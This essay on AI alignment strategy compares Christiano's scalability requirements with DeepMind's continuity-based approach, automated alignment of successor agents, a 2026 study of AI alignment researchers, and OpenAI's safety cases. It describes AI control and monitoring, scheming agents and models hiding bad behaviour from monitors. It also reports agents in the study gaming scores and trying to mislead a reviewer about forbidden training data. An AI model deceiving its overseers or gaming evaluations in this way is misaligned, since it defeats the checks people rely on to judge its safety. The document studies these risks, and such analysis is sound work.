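Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind aims to avoid severe harm from AGI. They weighed methods with more general theoretical guarantees, which they doubted would be ready in time, against more ad hoc and less polished methods that would be ready sooner. They based their choice on several assumptions about how AI will develop.

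Shah and colleagues relax the scalability requirement by assuming continuity, meaning that they expect no large jumps in general capability while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They therefore don't require their approach to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI. They prepare for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and defer work on later ones. Continuity also lets them test their methods on each generation of AI and correct mistaken assumptions. This relaxes the security requirement, because Christiano held that a case for security can't rest on observation alone.

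However, they assume nothing about how long each increase will take. Suppose researchers prepare for models three generations ahead. If a generation takes six months, they have a year and a half of warning. If automated research shortens it to one month, they have three months, even though no generation is a larger step than before. Small steps make tests on current models more informative about later ones, but they don't guarantee enough time to act on the results.

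Shah and colleagues think such acceleration is plausible, and they respond by having AI take on more of the safety work. They also see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, so they use AI to help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Neither assumption relaxes any of Christiano's requirements. Much the same expectations led him to ask for scalability and to design ALBA around increasingly capable overseers.

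Restricting research to the current paradigm relaxes the competitiveness requirement. Christiano wanted methods that would work with almost any technique a developer might prefer. Shah and colleagues consider only abilities that large general-purpose models acquire through gradient descent. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they also favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training. These safeguards may not help a developer who finds a better way to build AI.

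Their second line of defence departs further from Christiano's idea of security. They try to train a model that won't knowingly cause harm, but in case they fail, they also treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. This approach is now called AI control. A security failure in Christiano's sense then need not be a catastrophe, as long as the access limits and monitoring work.

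The two lines of defence can interfere with each other. In assessing another of his 11 proposals, Hubinger thought developers would probably have to build checks for deception into training. But Shah and colleagues warn that training against a monitor's verdicts could lead a model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

### Having AI systems align their successors

If an alignment method only has to last for the next few generations, somebody has to keep finding new ones. A leading proposal is to give this job to AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute and doubt that the plan is safe, describe it in three steps:

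1. Build agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that they are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Use them to gather evidence about the safety of each successive generation, while automating more and more of the research.
3. Hand over primary responsibility once agents do all the relevant work better than people.

At each stage, many copies of Agent *N* and a team of people look for ways to align Agent *N* + 1, then use their evidence to estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, Agent *N* + 1 joins the team and helps to assess Agent *N* + 2. Researchers hope the gap between generations stays small enough for each agent to do the research needed to align its successor.

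This requires much less of present-day researchers than full scalability does. They only have to align the first agent, and later researchers will have better tools. In his 2017 essay, Christiano said that a shortage of time and labour limited alignment research more than a lack of ideas did, and AI could supply both time and labour. It could also speed up repairs to an unscalable method. In the earlier example, where the method broke every six months, a team working twice as fast would finish each repair in four months instead of eight.

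### The August 2026 test of automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents already do some of this work. Chen was a fellow at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time worked on one of ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
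- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

After reviewing the literature, each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the method's code, and the agent then trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's outputs.

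For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to do well. Fractions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of about 0.43 but a geometric mean of about 0.32. They also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, whatever its safety score, as a rough check on the alignment tax.

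The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The best methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

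The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, while the researchers supplied about four ideas for each. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If every method were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner would score about 5 points above its true value. Chen and colleagues said they did not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggested that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

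They also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to the plan itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and its best solution used around 2,400 examples. This raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the weaker and stronger models were close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a capabilities index. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-related data, and Sonnet was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced the scores.

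A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, but some tried to mislead the reviewer about forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues noted that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents could test so many ideas because each test took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and a single two-day trial would use up an agent's whole allowance. Chen and colleagues worried that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. An agent also can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

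### Errors that neither people nor agents notice

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with that last limit. The critical step in their plan is judging whether the next agent is safe, and researchers can't get the answer from a benchmark. They also can't test a powerful agent by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to infer its behaviour from safer tests. People may be systematically wrong about what those tests imply, and an agent trained on human judgments would learn the same mistakes.

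This could happen even if no agent were scheming. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make errors that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

They are especially worried about combining evidence. Suppose an honest agent passes every test and a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. If we start with even odds and the agent passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming agent would pass them all. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 9%. A team that treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk about ninetyfold,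 even if every test result were correct.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the first sign of a mistake might be a misaligned agent already in use. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents have to learn to make these judgments reliably the first time. One way is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. Another is to divide the judgment into smaller ones, as in debate or iterated amplification. But some of the pieces will still require difficult judgment, and existing schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine pieces whose errors are related.

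The August study doesn't answer this objection, and its design partly reflects it. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks because an automated researcher's errors are easier to catch there, and they cite eliciting an AI's latent knowledge as an example of a harder task. They showed that agents can improve a score once people have chosen what to measure. The plan also needs agents that can judge whether a good score means their successor is safe, and nobody has yet tested this ability on a successor much more capable than its assessors.

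### Whether this abandons scalability

The plan is structured much like ALBA. Many copies of Agent *N*, working with people over weeks or months, form a slower and more capable system that oversees a successor. Both arguments rely on this larger system being able to keep up with each new agent, and both can fail because of the accumulated errors that researchers have measured in nested oversight experiments.

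ALBA and the automated plan differ in what researchers specify beforehand. Christiano fixed ALBA's training procedure in advance, so critics could examine the Oversight Lemma and find where it fails. In the automated plan, Agent 5 may align Agent 6 with a method nobody has thought of yet. Christiano worried about techniques that depend on future insights, so the plan does not meet his requirement as he stated it.

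I think the plan is better described as an unfinished scalable proposal than as an alternative to scalability. If it works for an unlimited number of generations, the procedure of research, assessment and handover keeps working as the underlying learning improves, which is what scalability means. Its supporters would need to explain why an agent that can reliably assess its successor will produce one that can do the same. Bowkis and colleagues include this question in the assessment. If the next agent will also do alignment research, they say, people must estimate whether they can evaluate that research well enough to judge the generation after it.

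Someone could also use the plan for only a few generations, for instance to produce an agent that can find a method that scales in Christiano's original sense. Hubinger listed helping with alignment research as one way an aligned system could reduce existential risk. Using the plan this way would postpone scalability rather than abandon it, but people would still have to recognise a sound method when an agent offered one.

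### A safety argument at each stage

Developers can also require a new argument before each step, without claiming that it will hold for later steps. Engineers call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies prepare one before training frontier models by reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and any of them could veto the training run.

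OpenAI's proposed safeguards fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include penalising models that exploit their test environments and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity. The guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

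The proposal keeps Christiano's demand for an explicit argument but doesn't require the argument to hold at every level of capability. This makes the argument easier to write and check, because it concerns one model whose training and safeguards are known. But a developer who can't write a convincing case for the next model must stop or lower the standard, a choice Christiano hoped people could avoid by using scalable methods.

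Like votes among copies of one agent, several vetoes add little protection if the reviewers all make the same mistake. The reviewers IT之家 lists, such as a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, also work for the company that a delay would hurt. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought it would vastly improve on existing practice if fully carried out.

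By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolating and monitoring a model during training, when its alignment is less certain, and more on alignment as the model gains wider access. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases, so this approach also gives up some competitiveness.

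A later proposal would apply such requirements across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in them grew. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If so, even a method that met all three of Christiano's requirements would not make it safe to build AI of unlimited capability.

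OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next limit, so its developer would not have to produce a new safety argument.
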